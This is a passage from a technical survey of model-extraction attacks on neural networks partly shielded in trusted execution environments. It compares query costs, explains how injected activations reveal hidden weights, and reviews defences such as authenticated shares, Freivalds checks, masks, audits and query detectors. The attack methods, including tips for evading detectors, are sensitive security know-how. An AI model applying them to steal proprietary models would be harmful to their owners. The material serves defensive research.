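The recovered weights had average errors between 0.0001 and 0.01 in most cases, which was enough to more than double GPT-2's perplexity. At most six minutes of further training brought perplexity nearly back to the original level. The copy also learns from the text used in this further training, so only the middle row measures what the client got from the queries alone. Li and colleagues expect the recovered weights to be less accurate for larger models.

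The attack is harder if the protocol hides part of the attention calculation, in which a language model compares the words in its input. The client can then recover only products of certain weight matrices. The attack could not recover one of these products, because solving for it would involve about 590,000 unknowns for each part of GPT-2's attention layers.

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) describes another case in which a client could recover weights without altering values. SIMC, a protocol designed to stop attacks like Muse's, checks that clients don't shift their shares. Fang and colleagues found that combining SIMC with a particular way of reusing encrypted circuits could reveal each ReLU's inputs and outputs. A client could then recover a linear layer by ordinary linear regression. In their test on one fully connected layer, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001.

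Natural inputs may be enough when a client can read the values entering and leaving every linear layer. In Muse and SEEK, the client couldn't read those values, so it altered them to find out what they were.

### Comparing the cost per parameter

In September 2022, Chen and Fan compared SEEK with earlier attacks. The table gives part of their comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker gets | Deepest network, in layers | Queries per parameter |
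|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | A trained replacement | No limit | Less than 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, by training | A trained replacement | No limit | Far less than 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues, by solving for weights | Equivalent weights | 2 | About 10 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Equivalent weights | 4 | About 200 |
| Muse | Exact weights | 10 | 1/number of classes |
| SEEK | Exact weights | No limit | About 50 |

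The figure for Carlini and colleagues is only rough, since their results ranged from about 24 to 312 queries per parameter. Since 2022, attacks on whole models have also reached deeper networks, but with many more queries per parameter. The attack in *Navigating the Deep* works out at more than 40,000 per parameter on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers. SEEK used 45.8 per parameter on a network with more than twice as many layers, even though it received only labels. Access to the points between layers seems to matter most in deep networks.

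The newer attacks on shuffled layers needed far fewer queries per parameter. Kim and Lee used about 0.02 queries per parameter on ResNet-20, which has 270,000 parameters. Li and colleagues used about 0.0006 on GPT-2, counting the roughly 85 million weights in its linear layers. In both attacks, each query returns a whole layer's output, which provides hundreds or thousands of equations.

### What carries over to a TEE

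These results apply most directly when the hidden segment is a single linear layer. An attacker at level (c) can set the layer's input and read all its outputs without SEEK's slow test. For example, ResNet-18's largest convolutions have 512 input channels, 512 output channels and about 2.4 million weights. Recovering one would take about 108 million queries at SEEK's average rate. With exact, undisguised outputs, 4,609 injected activations would be enough, and fewer might be enough because the same filters are applied across the image. Many of SOTER's hidden runs are only one layer long, but SOTER disguises the values that enter and leave them.

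A longer segment is much harder to attack. Muse's client cancels a ReLU by adding a number just before it and subtracting the same number just after. An attacker can't do this if both points are inside the TEE. They may be able to choose an input that turns every hidden unit on, but this reveals only the combined effect of the layers on either side of the ReLU, not the weights of each. SEEK has the same problem, because its client has to shift individual hidden values. The attacker would have to either train a replacement or use the methods for whole networks, which become much more demanding as depth increases.

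Some TEE designs create a boundary at every linear layer because they run only light operations inside the TEE and send heavy ones to the GPU. The TEE may add a random mask to an activation before sending it out, then remove the mask's effect from the GPU's result. The mask stops an attacker from reading the value but not from shifting it. If the true result is −3 and the attacker adds 5 to the masked result, the TEE removes the mask and gets 2. Unless the TEE checks the GPU's results, the attacker has much the same power as a client in Muse or SEEK.

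An attacker with a device can also make queries much faster. Run one after another, SEEK's 536 million queries would take about 230 years at SAFHIRE's speed for ResNet-20 (13.65 seconds per query), but nine months at SOTER's speed on VGG19.

Saini and colleagues showed that attacks at these boundaries can work on large language models. They targeted designs that save time by building their masks from a fixed set of secrets prepared in advance. Because the TEE reuses those secrets, an attacker can recover both the secret shuffling and the weights. Recovering the secrets for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes.

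## How do the three selection methods change when they choose activations?

All three methods can work at the boundary with small changes. Active learning can rank activations instead of photographs, Jacobian-based augmentation no longer has to keep pixels in range, and a generator can output activations directly. An attacker who wants a working copy should probably still keep most queries close to the activations real photographs produce, because a replacement trained on arbitrary vectors may learn the wrong part of the segment's behaviour. An attacker who wants the weights has more reason to query activations unlike those from real photographs.

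Much of this is inference, because nobody appears to have compared the three methods on a TEE-shielded segment with equal query budgets. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE but follows the inference protocol, so never alters an activation. *MirageNet* (2026), another design that splits a model between a TEE and a GPU, assumes an attacker who reads everything on the GPU and trains a replacement through black-box queries. Saini and colleagues let the attacker change the traffic, but their attack recovers the TEE's secrets algebraically, without training a replacement. The closest experiments come from split federated learning and an attack on a single transformer block.

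Unless otherwise noted, the attacker below has level (c) access, so they can set the input u of the hidden segment S and read its output v. R is their replacement for S.

### Active learning with a pool of activations

The attacker builds the pool by running public photographs through their copy of the front, F. This takes no queries. They then run each activation through R and the exposed back, B, rank the activations by applying a rule such as entropy or k-center to the outputs, and send the top-ranked activations to the TEE.

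The attacker can now enlarge the pool without new photographs by mixing activations. For example, averaging (4, 0) and (0, 2) gives (2, 1). A thousand photographs give 499,500 pairs to mix, and some mixtures may switch on combinations of hidden units that no photograph switches on.

However, mixing natural activations cannot produce an activation outside their span. In the earlier example of a linear layer whose two inputs were always equal, the attacker could not use natural activations to distinguish the weights (3, 1) from (0, 4). Any mixture or multiple of those activations also has two equal inputs, so the attacker still can't tell the weights apart.

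Rescaling activations can also mislead uncertainty sampling. In a ReLU network without biases, dividing u by ten divides every class score by ten. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the entropy of the probabilities rises from 0.44 to 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10. Uncertainty sampling would therefore tend to select shrunken copies of activations the replacement already handles well. A safer rule is to train two replacements from different starting weights and send the activations on which their outputs differ most, relative to the outputs' size. DisGUIDE similarly uses disagreement to train its generator.

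At level (d), where the attacker receives only the label, they can mix activations to find a class boundary. If one activation gives "cat" and another gives "dog", they can repeatedly halve the interval between the two, as in the earlier threshold example. Blending two photographs would also work, but the search would be limited to activations that F can produce.

### Jacobian-based augmentation without pixel limits

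At the boundary, the attacker differentiates the replacement's score for a class with respect to u instead of the pixels, and so doesn't need to go back through F. Each coordinate of the new activation is

u′ᵢ = uᵢ + λ · sᵢ · sign(∂score/∂uᵢ),

where sᵢ is the typical spread of coordinate i among natural activations. The original method had no need for sᵢ because all pixels share the same range. Activations may not. If one coordinate usually varies by 10 and another by 0.01, a fixed step of 0.1 barely moves the first and moves the second ten times as far as it normally goes.

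An attacker who can read v doesn't need a class score. They can follow the derivative of any output of R, or of a random weighted sum of its outputs, and use a different output or sum each round for variety.

On images, augmentation's main weakness was that its queries stayed close to the seeds. An attacker at the boundary can take much larger steps or reverse a coordinate's sign. Whether this helps depends on S's first operation. If it is a ReLU, every negative value becomes zero, so pushing a coordinate further below zero wastes the query. If it is a convolution and F ends with a ReLU, the convolution will process negative values that no photograph could have produced.

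The set still doubles every round, and R's derivatives can still be bad at the start. The method also has no advantage on a single linear layer, where the derivatives are the same everywhere and any d + 1 suitable activations reveal all the weights.

### Generators that output activations

A generator for activations turns random numbers z into u = G(z) and trains against the disagreement between S and R. To improve G, the attacker needs to know how the loss L changes with u. The part that passes through the real network is

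∂L/∂v · ∂S/∂u.

The attacker can compute the first factor exactly by reading v, running their copy of B on it, and backpropagating from the final scores to v. They lack only the derivative of the shielded segment.

They can estimate the gradient of the loss with respect to u using the same kind of extra queries that DFME and MAZE use on images. Suppose ∂L/∂v is (1, −1), and moving u by 0.1 in some direction changes v from (2.0, 3.0) to (2.3, 3.1). Since v changes by (0.3, 0.1), the loss changes by about 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the slope in that direction is about 0.2/0.1 = 2. This works even if the app shows only a label, whereas DFME's estimate fails in that case.

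The accuracy of each estimate depends mainly on how many numbers u contains, so knowing B does not improve it much. With one random direction, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 1/√d, or 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 image. Early layers of a VGG-style network for such images can output 65,536 numbers, which gives 0.004, while the last convolutional block may output only 512, which gives 0.04. Generating activations could therefore make the search easier at a late boundary and harder at an early one.

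The attacker can avoid the estimates by training two stand-ins and searching for activations on which they disagree. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) reports that, on whole models, two students give a better guide to the target's gradient than DFME's explicit estimates do. Using two stand-ins would also suit level (d), where the attacker can't read v.

A generator of activations needs a limit on its output, which image generators usually have built in because pixels have a fixed range. Without a limit, the generator could increase the disagreement just by making u larger. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying u by ten multiplies the difference between S and R by ten, although the attacker learns nothing new from the query. The attacker could cap the size of u or divide the loss by the size of v. With some public photographs, they could also train G to match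 the means and spreads of the activations that F produces from them.

### Split federated learning: chosen inputs and returned gradients

In split federated learning, several clients train a shared model. Each client runs the front layers on its own data and sends the activation and the correct label to a server, which runs the remaining layers. To let the client train the front layers, the server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, but no predictions.

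*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) studied a dishonest client that tries to copy the server's layers. The client knows the front of the network and the architecture of the server's part. The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows the replacement's accuracy when the server held two, five or eight layers and the server's weights were nearly fixed, as they would be in a TEE.

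| Training inputs | Gradient queries | 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images, adjusted with the server's gradients | 100,000 | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| Images from a generator | 100,000 | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Related photographs (CIFAR-100), with R trained to match the server's gradients | 100,000 | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 real training images | 0 | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
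| 1,000 real training images, without the front layers | 0 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

The paper's headline result, over 90% accuracy against a server with five layers, came from an attacker who sent no gradient queries. The attacker copied the front of the network and trained the rest on 1,000 correctly labelled images from the original training set. Copying the front added 41 points of accuracy, which fits the finding from TEE-shielded networks that exposed weights matter more than queries.

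The first two attacks resemble Jacobian-based augmentation and data-free generators. In the first attack, the client starts with a noise image and a label, then repeatedly changes the image to lower the server's loss for that label. At 20 steps per image, 100,000 queries produce 5,000 images. In the second, the client trains a generator for the same goal. Both attacks therefore search for inputs that the server classifies confidently rather than inputs that the replacement gets wrong.

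The ranking also depended on the network. With five layers of MobileNetV2 on the server, matching gradients on photographs reached 91.9%, compared with 61.1% for adjusted noise and 57.6% for the generator. An attacker could not conclude from these tests that any one way of choosing inputs is best.

Two differences limit how far these results apply to a TEE. The client could have sent any activation, but in all these attacks it created or chose images and ran them through the front, so the attacks do not test arbitrary activations. The client also received a gradient, which contains as many numbers as the activation. For a linear function with one output, a single gradient reveals every weight except the bias. A TEE that only runs inference returns no gradients, so the attacker would have to estimate them with many forward queries.

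In a separate test, Li and colleagues let the client see predictions and ran DFME, which needed two million queries to copy the server's five layers with high accuracy. Copying part of the model was much easier than copying all of it.

### Vertical federated learning: a proposal without a test

*A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a related arrangement in which organisations hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank has their transactions and an online shop has their purchases. A party without labels runs its own layers and sends the activation to the party with the labels, which runs the final layers.

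Yu and colleagues suggest in their survey that the sending party could use a generator to copy those final layers by querying the model for predictions. They cite DFME as the attack, but acknowledge that it was not originally proposed for this setting and report no experiment there.

An attacker who sends activations could replace them with generated ones. However, the other party may add its own data to the calculation, so the attacker would control only part of the final layers' input. Each request also refers to a record that all the parties share, which could limit the number of useful queries.

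### How injected activations can make a copy worse

Suppose S is a single ReLU, and natural activations are always 1, 2 or 3. The attacker's replacement is too simple to contain a ReLU and can only multiply its input by a number a. Training on the natural activations gives a = 1, and the replacement then matches S exactly on them.

Now suppose the attacker also injects −1, −2 and −3, for which S returns zero. The multiplier with the smallest total squared error is

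a = (1 + 4 + 9) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 9) = 0.5.

The replacement now halves every natural output. The extra answers were correct, but the replacement could not fit them all and lost accuracy where the product needs it. A replacement with its own ReLU would have fitted all six.

An attacker who knows the architecture can give R the same capacity as S, but training may not find weights that use it well. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) met this problem in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* when they sent arbitrary vectors into a hidden block. A replacement of the correct width often got stuck during training and missed some hidden units. So they trained one twice as wide, merged units that did the same job, and cut it back to the correct width.

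Li and colleagues' tests with different widths give mixed evidence on whether unnatural inputs require more capacity. With five hidden layers and 10,000 gradient queries, halving the replacement's width lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 65.7% for the generator attack, but only from 90.8% to 90.1% for training on real images. The generator attack's larger drop is consistent with a need for more capacity. But doubling the width also lowered its accuracy, to 74.3%, so capacity is not the whole explanation.

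Conversely, a replacement trained only on real inputs can do badly on unnatural ones, as Jagielski and colleagues' clothing experiment showed.

The attacker can reduce the risk by keeping some natural activations for validation and giving natural examples more weight in training. They could also train on injected activations first and finish on natural ones. Only some queries need to be natural, but those require suitable photographs, which an attacker using a data-free generator may not have.

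### Natural, perturbed and arbitrary queries compared

The table lists what each kind of activation should be good for. The entries are inferences from the linear results, the whole-model attacks and the example above, not from a direct comparison.

| Activations sent | Task accuracy | Weight recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, from suitable photographs | Usually the best starting point | Misses directions and hidden units that photographs don't use |
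| Mixtures of natural ones | Useful when photographs are scarce | Can switch on new combinations of units, but adds no directions |
| Natural ones with small changes | Helps near the originals, especially for adversarial examples | Adds directions, but rounding can hide small effects |
| Arbitrary vectors | Can harm a replacement that can't fit them all | Best for exposing unused weights, if the vectors reach them |

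The quality of the attacker's photographs could change how the methods rank on task accuracy. If the photographs are as unsuitable as handwritten digits were for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier, perturbed or arbitrary activations might do better than natural ones. With a good pool of photographs, injected queries may add little because the exposed layers and a public model already provide so much.

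For weight recovery in ReLU layers, Zheng and colleagues prove that a replacement matching the oracle exactly throughout a region of inputs must contain every hidden unit that switches on or off inside that region, assuming no two units switch in exactly the same place. The match doesn't identify units that switch elsewhere, so an attacker who wants all the weights has to spread queries widely enough to make every unit switch. Zheng and colleagues used two groups of random vectors, one near the edge of the possible range and one inside it, and weighted the groups equally in training.

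### Normalisation limits where a vector can go

The normalisation in Zheng and colleagues' block, RMSNorm, computes

N(u) = u / √(ε + |u|²/d),

where d is the number of coordinates and ε is a tiny constant, followed by a fixed scaling of each coordinate. With two coordinates, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13), so larger values gain the attacker almost nothing.

The normalised activation always has a length below √d, so some hidden units can never switch on. With d = 2, the limit is about 1.41, so a unit that switches on only when the first coordinate exceeds 2 will stay off for every possible query. The attacker can't recover that unit's weights by injecting activations before the normalisation, but doesn't need them to make a copy.

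Transformer blocks also have a residual connection, which adds the block's input to the output of its layers. If the input is very large, rounding can erase the part the attacker wants to see. In the 16-bit format FP16, numbers just above 4,096 are four apart, so adding 0.7 to 4,096 gives 4,096.

Image classifiers such as ResNet usually use batch normalisation instead. After training, batch normalisation applies fixed constants to each channel, so larger activations still have a larger effect.

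### Attention mixes the tokens

In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over several tokens. The layer computes scores from pairs of tokens and converts them to weights. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the attacker sends a single token, its weight is 1 whatever its score, so the attacker learns nothing about how the layer computes scores. The attacker has to choose whole sequences to learn that.

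Zheng and colleagues' attacker reads only the last token's output from the whole block, after both attention and the feed-forward network, the pair of ordinary layers that follows it. The attack separates the parts in order:

1. The attacker sends sequences that end in a zero vector. All the scores are then zero, so every token gets the same weight. By varying how many tokens are non-zero, the attacker recovers the combined linear effect of all the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer.
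2. They send single tokens. Because they now know what attention does to one token, they can calculate the feed-forward network's input and output and train a replacement for it.
3. They send chosen sequences to separate the heads. Each comes with a copy in which every sign is reversed. This leaves the scores unchanged but reverses the attention output, which gives the attacker a second equation for working out that output.
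4. They adjust all the recovered weights together to match the block's outputs.

The largest version with ReLUs had 788,224 parameters and took 368,432 queries, or 0.47 per parameter. According to the attack's published schedule, the third step took about half of these queries and the feed-forward network took 44%. At SOTER's speed on VGG19, the queries would take about four and a half hours in total.

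This is strong evidence that chosen vectors can recover a complicated segment, but it doesn't compare ways of choosing them. The block had random rather than trained weights and no positional encoding, which most language models use to represent token order. The test inputs were also random vectors, so the results provide little direct evidence about accuracy on text.

### Number formats hide small changes

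The same attack on blocks of the same size used 368,432 queries in each of the four number formats, but its accuracy varied greatly between formats. The table gives relative errors, so 0.01 means 1%.

| Format | Error in the block's output | Error in the worst-recovered hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 32-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP16 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |
| BF16 | 0.007 | 0.031 |

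BF16 is a 16-bit format that covers a wider range than FP16 with less precision. Even in BF16, the copy's output was within 1%, which may be enough for a working product.

Low precision causes the most trouble for methods that compare two nearby queries. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. If a small step changes an output in this range by 0.001, the attacker will usually see no change. A generator that estimates gradients would need larger steps, which make the estimate less accurate where S curves. Zheng and colleagues avoided tiny steps and trained their replacement on widely spaced inputs.

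Saini and colleagues describe some TEE designs that instead convert activations to fixed-point integers and calculate modulo a large prime, so results that reach the prime start again from zero. With a prime of 101, for example, 2 × 60 gives 19 rather than 120. An attacker who injects a very large value could get a misleading answer unless they allow for this.

### Depth

Recovering even one layer beyond the first can take many queries. The feed-forward network in the largest ReLU block has 256 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 256 outputs. If an attacker could inject into its two linear layers separately and read exact answers, they would need 257 + 1,025 = 1,282 queries. Zheng and colleagues used 163,840 to recover the two layers together. Some of the difference comes from their generous sampling and from allowing for low precision, so it isn't the minimum number of extra queries the ReLU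 requires. They leave connected blocks to future work.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, all the attacks did much worse when the server held eight layers instead of five. This was partly because the client had three fewer layers to copy. On CIFAR-100, the attacks without training data failed even with five hidden layers. The best reached 15.4%, compared with 68.6% for the original model.

*Taylor Unswift* (2024), which proposes a way to hide weights in language models, reports an attack that used ordinary text. The attacker replaced the hidden feed-forward weights of Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained them to reproduce the original model's output. The copy's perplexity was 256.62, compared with 12.72 for the original. The attacker could not query the hidden layers separately in this test. If a TEE design exposed the input and output of each feed-forward network, the attacker could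 train the replacements one at a time, and errors in one would not affect the training of the next.

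## Can the secure hardware refuse activations that no real input produced?

An enclave can refuse injected activations only by checking every step of the calculation from the original input to the boundary, because it cannot reliably recognise them by inspection. Cryptographic protocols such as Muse do this for clients on a network, but they are slow. TEESlice has most of the parts needed to do it on a device.

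Even with a perfect check, the attacker can still choose the original input. Blocking injected activations therefore means the attacker must go back to querying the whole network with images.

### What the enclave would have to verify

The enclave receives a vector u and must determine whether a real input produced it. If F ends with a ReLU, no photograph can produce a negative number, so the enclave can immediately reject a vector such as (2, −1). It can also reject values far outside the usual range. These tests take very little computation, but an attacker can pass them by keeping the injected values positive and moderate.

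A stricter test would check whether any image x gives F(x) = u. This requires inverting F, which takes far more computation than running it forwards. The test would not help much either, because x could be random noise or the output of a data-free generator.

To accept only real inputs, the enclave would need to verify that x came from a genuine source and that the GPU computed F(x) correctly. A camera that signed its photographs could help verify the source, although the attacker could still point it at a screen. Muse, SIMC, TEESlice and MazeNet deal only with the computation.

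The enclave could run F itself, but then F would no longer be exposed and the owner would lose the speed that splitting the network was meant to provide.

### Authenticated values in Muse and SIMC

In cryptographic inference, the client and server each hold a share of a hidden value, and a dishonest client can shift the value by submitting an altered share. Muse prevents this with a message authentication code, a tag that depends on a secret key. In a simplified version, the tag is the hidden value multiplied by a key that only the server knows, and the client and server each hold a share of the tag too.

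Suppose the hidden value is −3 and the key is 7, so the tag is their product, −21. The client adds 5 to its share, which turns the value into 2. The tag should now be 14, so the client would also have to add 35 to its share of the tag. The client doesn't know the key, so it can only guess. With 44-bit numbers, a common setting, a guess is right about once in 18 trillion attempts.

Muse computes each ReLU with a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit that the client can run only with the right keys, called labels. Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain that the usual way of handing over labels can't check whether the client's input is consistent with earlier steps. Muse releases the labels only if the tag is valid.

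Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared Muse with an equivalent protocol that relies on a trustworthy client. Once the client's input had arrived, Muse took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long and used 1.4 times as much communication. The main overhead comes earlier, in a preparation phase, where Muse used 20 times as much communication as Delphi, the protocol it extends. Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe their code as an academic prototype that is not ready for production.

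*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) attributes almost 99% of Muse's communication to the non-linear layers, which are mainly ReLUs. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a protocol for these layers that needs less communication. It delivers each result and its tag by reusing the garbled circuit's output labels as one-time pads, which are random numbers that each hide a single value. For typical settings, the formulas in *SIMC 2.0* give about 190 KB per ReLU for Muse and 4 KB for SIMC, excluding a part that depends on the size of the circuit.

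Overall, SIMC used 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster. Chandran and colleagues report that it also outperformed the best existing protocol for trusted clients. Xu and colleagues then made SIMC another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster.

These protocols are still slow by the standards of a phone. Fang and colleagues compared SIMC with their own successor, CRISP, on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier:

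| Phase | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 32.8 seconds, 4,063 MB | 16.4 seconds, 78 MB |
| Inference | 34.5 seconds, 2,244 MB | 22.4 seconds, 136 MB |

CRISP checks all the layers together at the end. The server combines their tags, using random multipliers, into a sum that is zero if the client followed the rules. If the sum is not zero, the server withholds its share of the final answer, and the client learns only that the check failed.

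The number format can weaken such a check. CRISP uses 32-bit integers, which wrap around at 2³². If the client shifts a value by 2³¹, the tag must change by 0 or 2³¹, depending on whether the key is even or odd, so the client can guess the right change half the time. Fang and colleagues point to a known remedy, which adds bits to the calculation. Each added bit halves the client's chance of cheating successfully.

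None of this restricts what the client sends to the first layer. Fang and colleagues' security proof explicitly allows a dishonest client to substitute a different input. The tags only ensure that every later value follows from whatever the client sent.

Tags cannot be applied directly to a TEE that holds only the middle of a network. Muse's server can tag each value as it arises because it takes part in every layer, whereas the TEE takes no part in F. A tag computed on the attacker's own GPU would not show that an activation came from a real input.

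### Checking the GPU's arithmetic

An enclave can check a large multiplication without repeating it. TEESlice does this with Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the GPU has to multiply an activation h by a weight matrix W. The enclave picks a secret random vector s in advance and computes s̃ = Ws. When the GPU returns a result y, the enclave tests whether

y · s = h · s̃.

If y is correct, both sides equal hᵀWs. For example, let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let s be (2, 1), so that s̃ is (4, 10). For h = (5, 6), the correct result is (23, 34), and both sides equal 80. If the GPU returns (24, 34), the left side becomes 82, so the enclave rejects the result.

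For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the test takes 1,024 multiplications, while computing the layer takes 262,144.

Zhang and colleagues say the enclave can run this test periodically. Whether that is enough depends on what the enclave does when a query fails. Suppose it tests a random 1% of queries and the attacker tampers with 513, which is enough to solve for a 512-input linear layer if the outputs are exact. The attacker would escape detection about 0.6% of the time. This would protect the model well if a single failure disabled it permanently, but poorly if the enclave only rejected the query it had tested.

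SOTER tests the GPU with inputs whose correct outputs the enclave already has. The enclave mixes these test inputs with genuine activations and stops if the GPU returns a wrong output for any test input.

Both methods test whether the GPU computed correctly, but not whether its input was genuine. In the example, an attacker could invent the activation h = (100, −7), multiply it by W correctly and submit both h and the result, (79, 172). Both sides of the test would equal 330, so the test would pass even though no photograph produced h.

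The enclave can catch this only if it can determine what h should have been. In TEESlice it can, because all the ReLUs run inside the TEE. The enclave receives each linear layer's result, tests it, applies the ReLU and sends out the next activation. If it tested every layer on every query, the attacker could choose only the original image. In a design such as DarkneTZ, which runs the whole front of the network outside the TEE, the enclave has no record of what h should be, because it first receives h from the attacker's side of the device.

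Keeping that record means sending activations back and forth at every linear layer. *MazeNet* (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic at 86 MB for VGG16 and 121 MB for DenseNet201, a much deeper image classifier.

### Masks on the boundary

TEESlice also hides the activations it sends to the GPU. The enclave rounds each one to 8 bits, adds a random mask and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The GPU applies its weights to the masked activation. The enclave then subtracts the mask's effect, which was computed in advance.

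Suppose the activation is 20, the mask is 95, the prime is 101 and the weight is 3. The GPU receives 20 + 95 − 101 = 14 and returns 3 × 14 = 42. The enclave subtracts 3 × 95 = 285 to get −243, then adds 101 three times to get 60, which is 3 × 20. Since every mask is equally likely, the 14 could have come from any activation.

A mask alone would not stop the attacker from shifting hidden values, but Freivalds' algorithm detects changes to the GPU's result.

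Zhang and colleagues measured TEESlice's speed on a desktop computer with SGX and a GPU. The table gives images per second, with ranges across four datasets.

| Network | Entirely in the TEE | TEESlice | No shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 41 to 86 | 495 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.7 | 47 to 65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42 to 73 | 103 |

TEESlice is therefore much faster than full shielding, but between 1.4 and 12 times slower than an unprotected network. Zhang and colleagues list the masks among the parts they built for this test, but not the check on the GPU's results, so the speeds may not include the time this check takes.

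Masks and the secret questions in a check like SOTER's are secure only if the enclave never reuses them. Saini and colleagues broke both masks and integrity checks in designs that build them from a small fixed set of precomputed secrets. Designers should therefore use fresh randomness for every query, even though it takes more computation.

Computing the effect of each fresh mask takes the same large multiplication that the TEE was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's provider or the enclave could do this ahead of time. An enclave can regenerate a random mask from a short seed, but it has to store the mask's effect. Going by MazeNet's traffic figures, that would take roughly 52 MB per image for VGG16, or 52 GB for a thousand images.

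*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) uses masks without checking the results. It splits each weight matrix in important layers into two parts that add up to the original. A trusted machine keeps a few components that carry most of the useful information, and an untrusted machine holds the rest and does most of the arithmetic.

SLIP's security proof assumes that the attacker is semi-honest and that nobody tampers with messages. Yet Refael and colleagues describe an attacker with full control of the untrusted machine, who could break both assumptions. For example, when an unsplit layer comes before a split one, the untrusted machine computes the activation and passes it to the trusted machine, so the attacker could send a different activation.

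The published protocol also appears vulnerable to an attacker who only reads data. If a split layer sits between two unsplit layers, the untrusted machine computes the split layer's input and then receives its output unmasked. Refael and colleagues themselves warn that someone who knows a layer's inputs and outputs may be able to solve for its weights.

*SLIP-SEC* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, says that under its assumptions about the attacker, the protocol exposes no more than ordinary queries would. It presents the method as a complement to trusted hardware.

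### Audits after the fact

Shanker and colleagues designed MazeNet to protect a company's model from the cloud provider that runs it. MazeNet runs parts of the network outside the TEE and checks some of that work later. The first and last layers always stay inside. Before moving other layers outside, the company adds fake neurons and layers to disguise the real ones.

The provider has to sign the input and output of each outside part with its private key. The enclave verifies the signatures before it continues. During an audit, the company's software picks some of these computations at random and repeats them inside a TEE or with an independent party.

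To catch injection, an audit also has to compare each signed input with the activation the previous enclave sent. Otherwise, a correct computation on an invented activation would pass.

The signatures slow down inference, but the audits do not, because they run when the system is idle. On VGG16, MazeNet still took only 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 3 seconds when everything ran in a TEE. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet201, it saved no time, because signing and moving data took longer than the neural network calculations. The disguise also raised the total arithmetic by a factor of five to eight.

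Audits work better against a cloud provider than against a phone's owner. A provider that signs false results leaves evidence against itself and risks losing its business. Someone attacking their own phone may have little to fear from a later audit, because they will already have the answers by then. An audit could still help if the device had to pass one regularly to keep working.

### Looking for unusual queries

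A detector can look for patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query with the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do. Juuti and colleagues reported that it detected all extraction attacks known at the time, without false alarms.

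Jacobian-based augmentation leaves an obvious pattern in the distances between queries. If the attacker changes each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by 0.1, the new image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original. These distances cluster around 2.8 unless many pixels reach their minimum or maximum value. Real photographs from a large pool don't leave this pattern, because the distances between them can vary as much as those between an ordinary user's photographs.

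Running a detector of this kind at the boundary would be harder. An enclave in the middle of the network would have to compare activations without the final label. It would also need to store activations from earlier queries. An early VGG-style layer that outputs 65,536 numbers produces about 262 KB per query at 32-bit precision, so the 128 MB of protected memory in older versions of SGX would hold only about 500 queries. Storing summaries would save memory but give the detector less information. An attacker could also divide the queries among several devices so that none received the full pattern.

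A strict detector might also raise false alarms and lock out legitimate users. A user who photographs the same object ten times, or an app that processes video, will produce clusters of very similar activations.

The attacks that are hardest to detect may also be the most useful for building a working copy. Natural activations are usually the best starting point, and mixtures of them could stay within the normal range. A detector is more likely to catch someone who wants the exact weights and sends vectors unlike any that a photograph produces.

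That attacker could switch to small changes around natural activations, which would take more queries only if the outputs are noisy. In a linear layer with noisy outputs, making the changes ten times smaller takes 100 times as many queries for the same precision. A detector could therefore increase the number of queries needed to recover the weights without making recovery impossible.

### Removing the boundary

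Running the whole network inside the TEE is the surest way to stop injection, because it leaves no exposed boundary. The attacker can then only send an input and read the output.

On Zhang and colleagues' desktop computer, the three networks ran 37 to 76 times slower with full shielding than with none. Fully shielded, ResNet-18 still processed 7.7 images per second, which is enough for an app that identifies one photograph at a time but too slow for live video. A phone or a small sensor may be much slower, and the network may not fit in its secure memory.

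A confidential GPU extends the protected area to the accelerator, so the large multiplications can run at close to normal speed without exposing the weights or activations. Saini and colleagues list NVIDIA's version alongside newer TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm that ease the limits on memory and performance. They say that limited availability and the difficulty of securing untrusted accelerators still hold back adoption. On phones and cameras, designers often still have to choose between full shielding and a split network with checks at the boundary.

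Neither choice stops an attacker from training a replacement on ordinary queries. Refael and colleagues say that SLIP does not prevent someone from reconstructing a model using only its inputs and outputs. They know of no rigorous defence against such attacks, only ad hoc measures such as rate limits and noisy answers.

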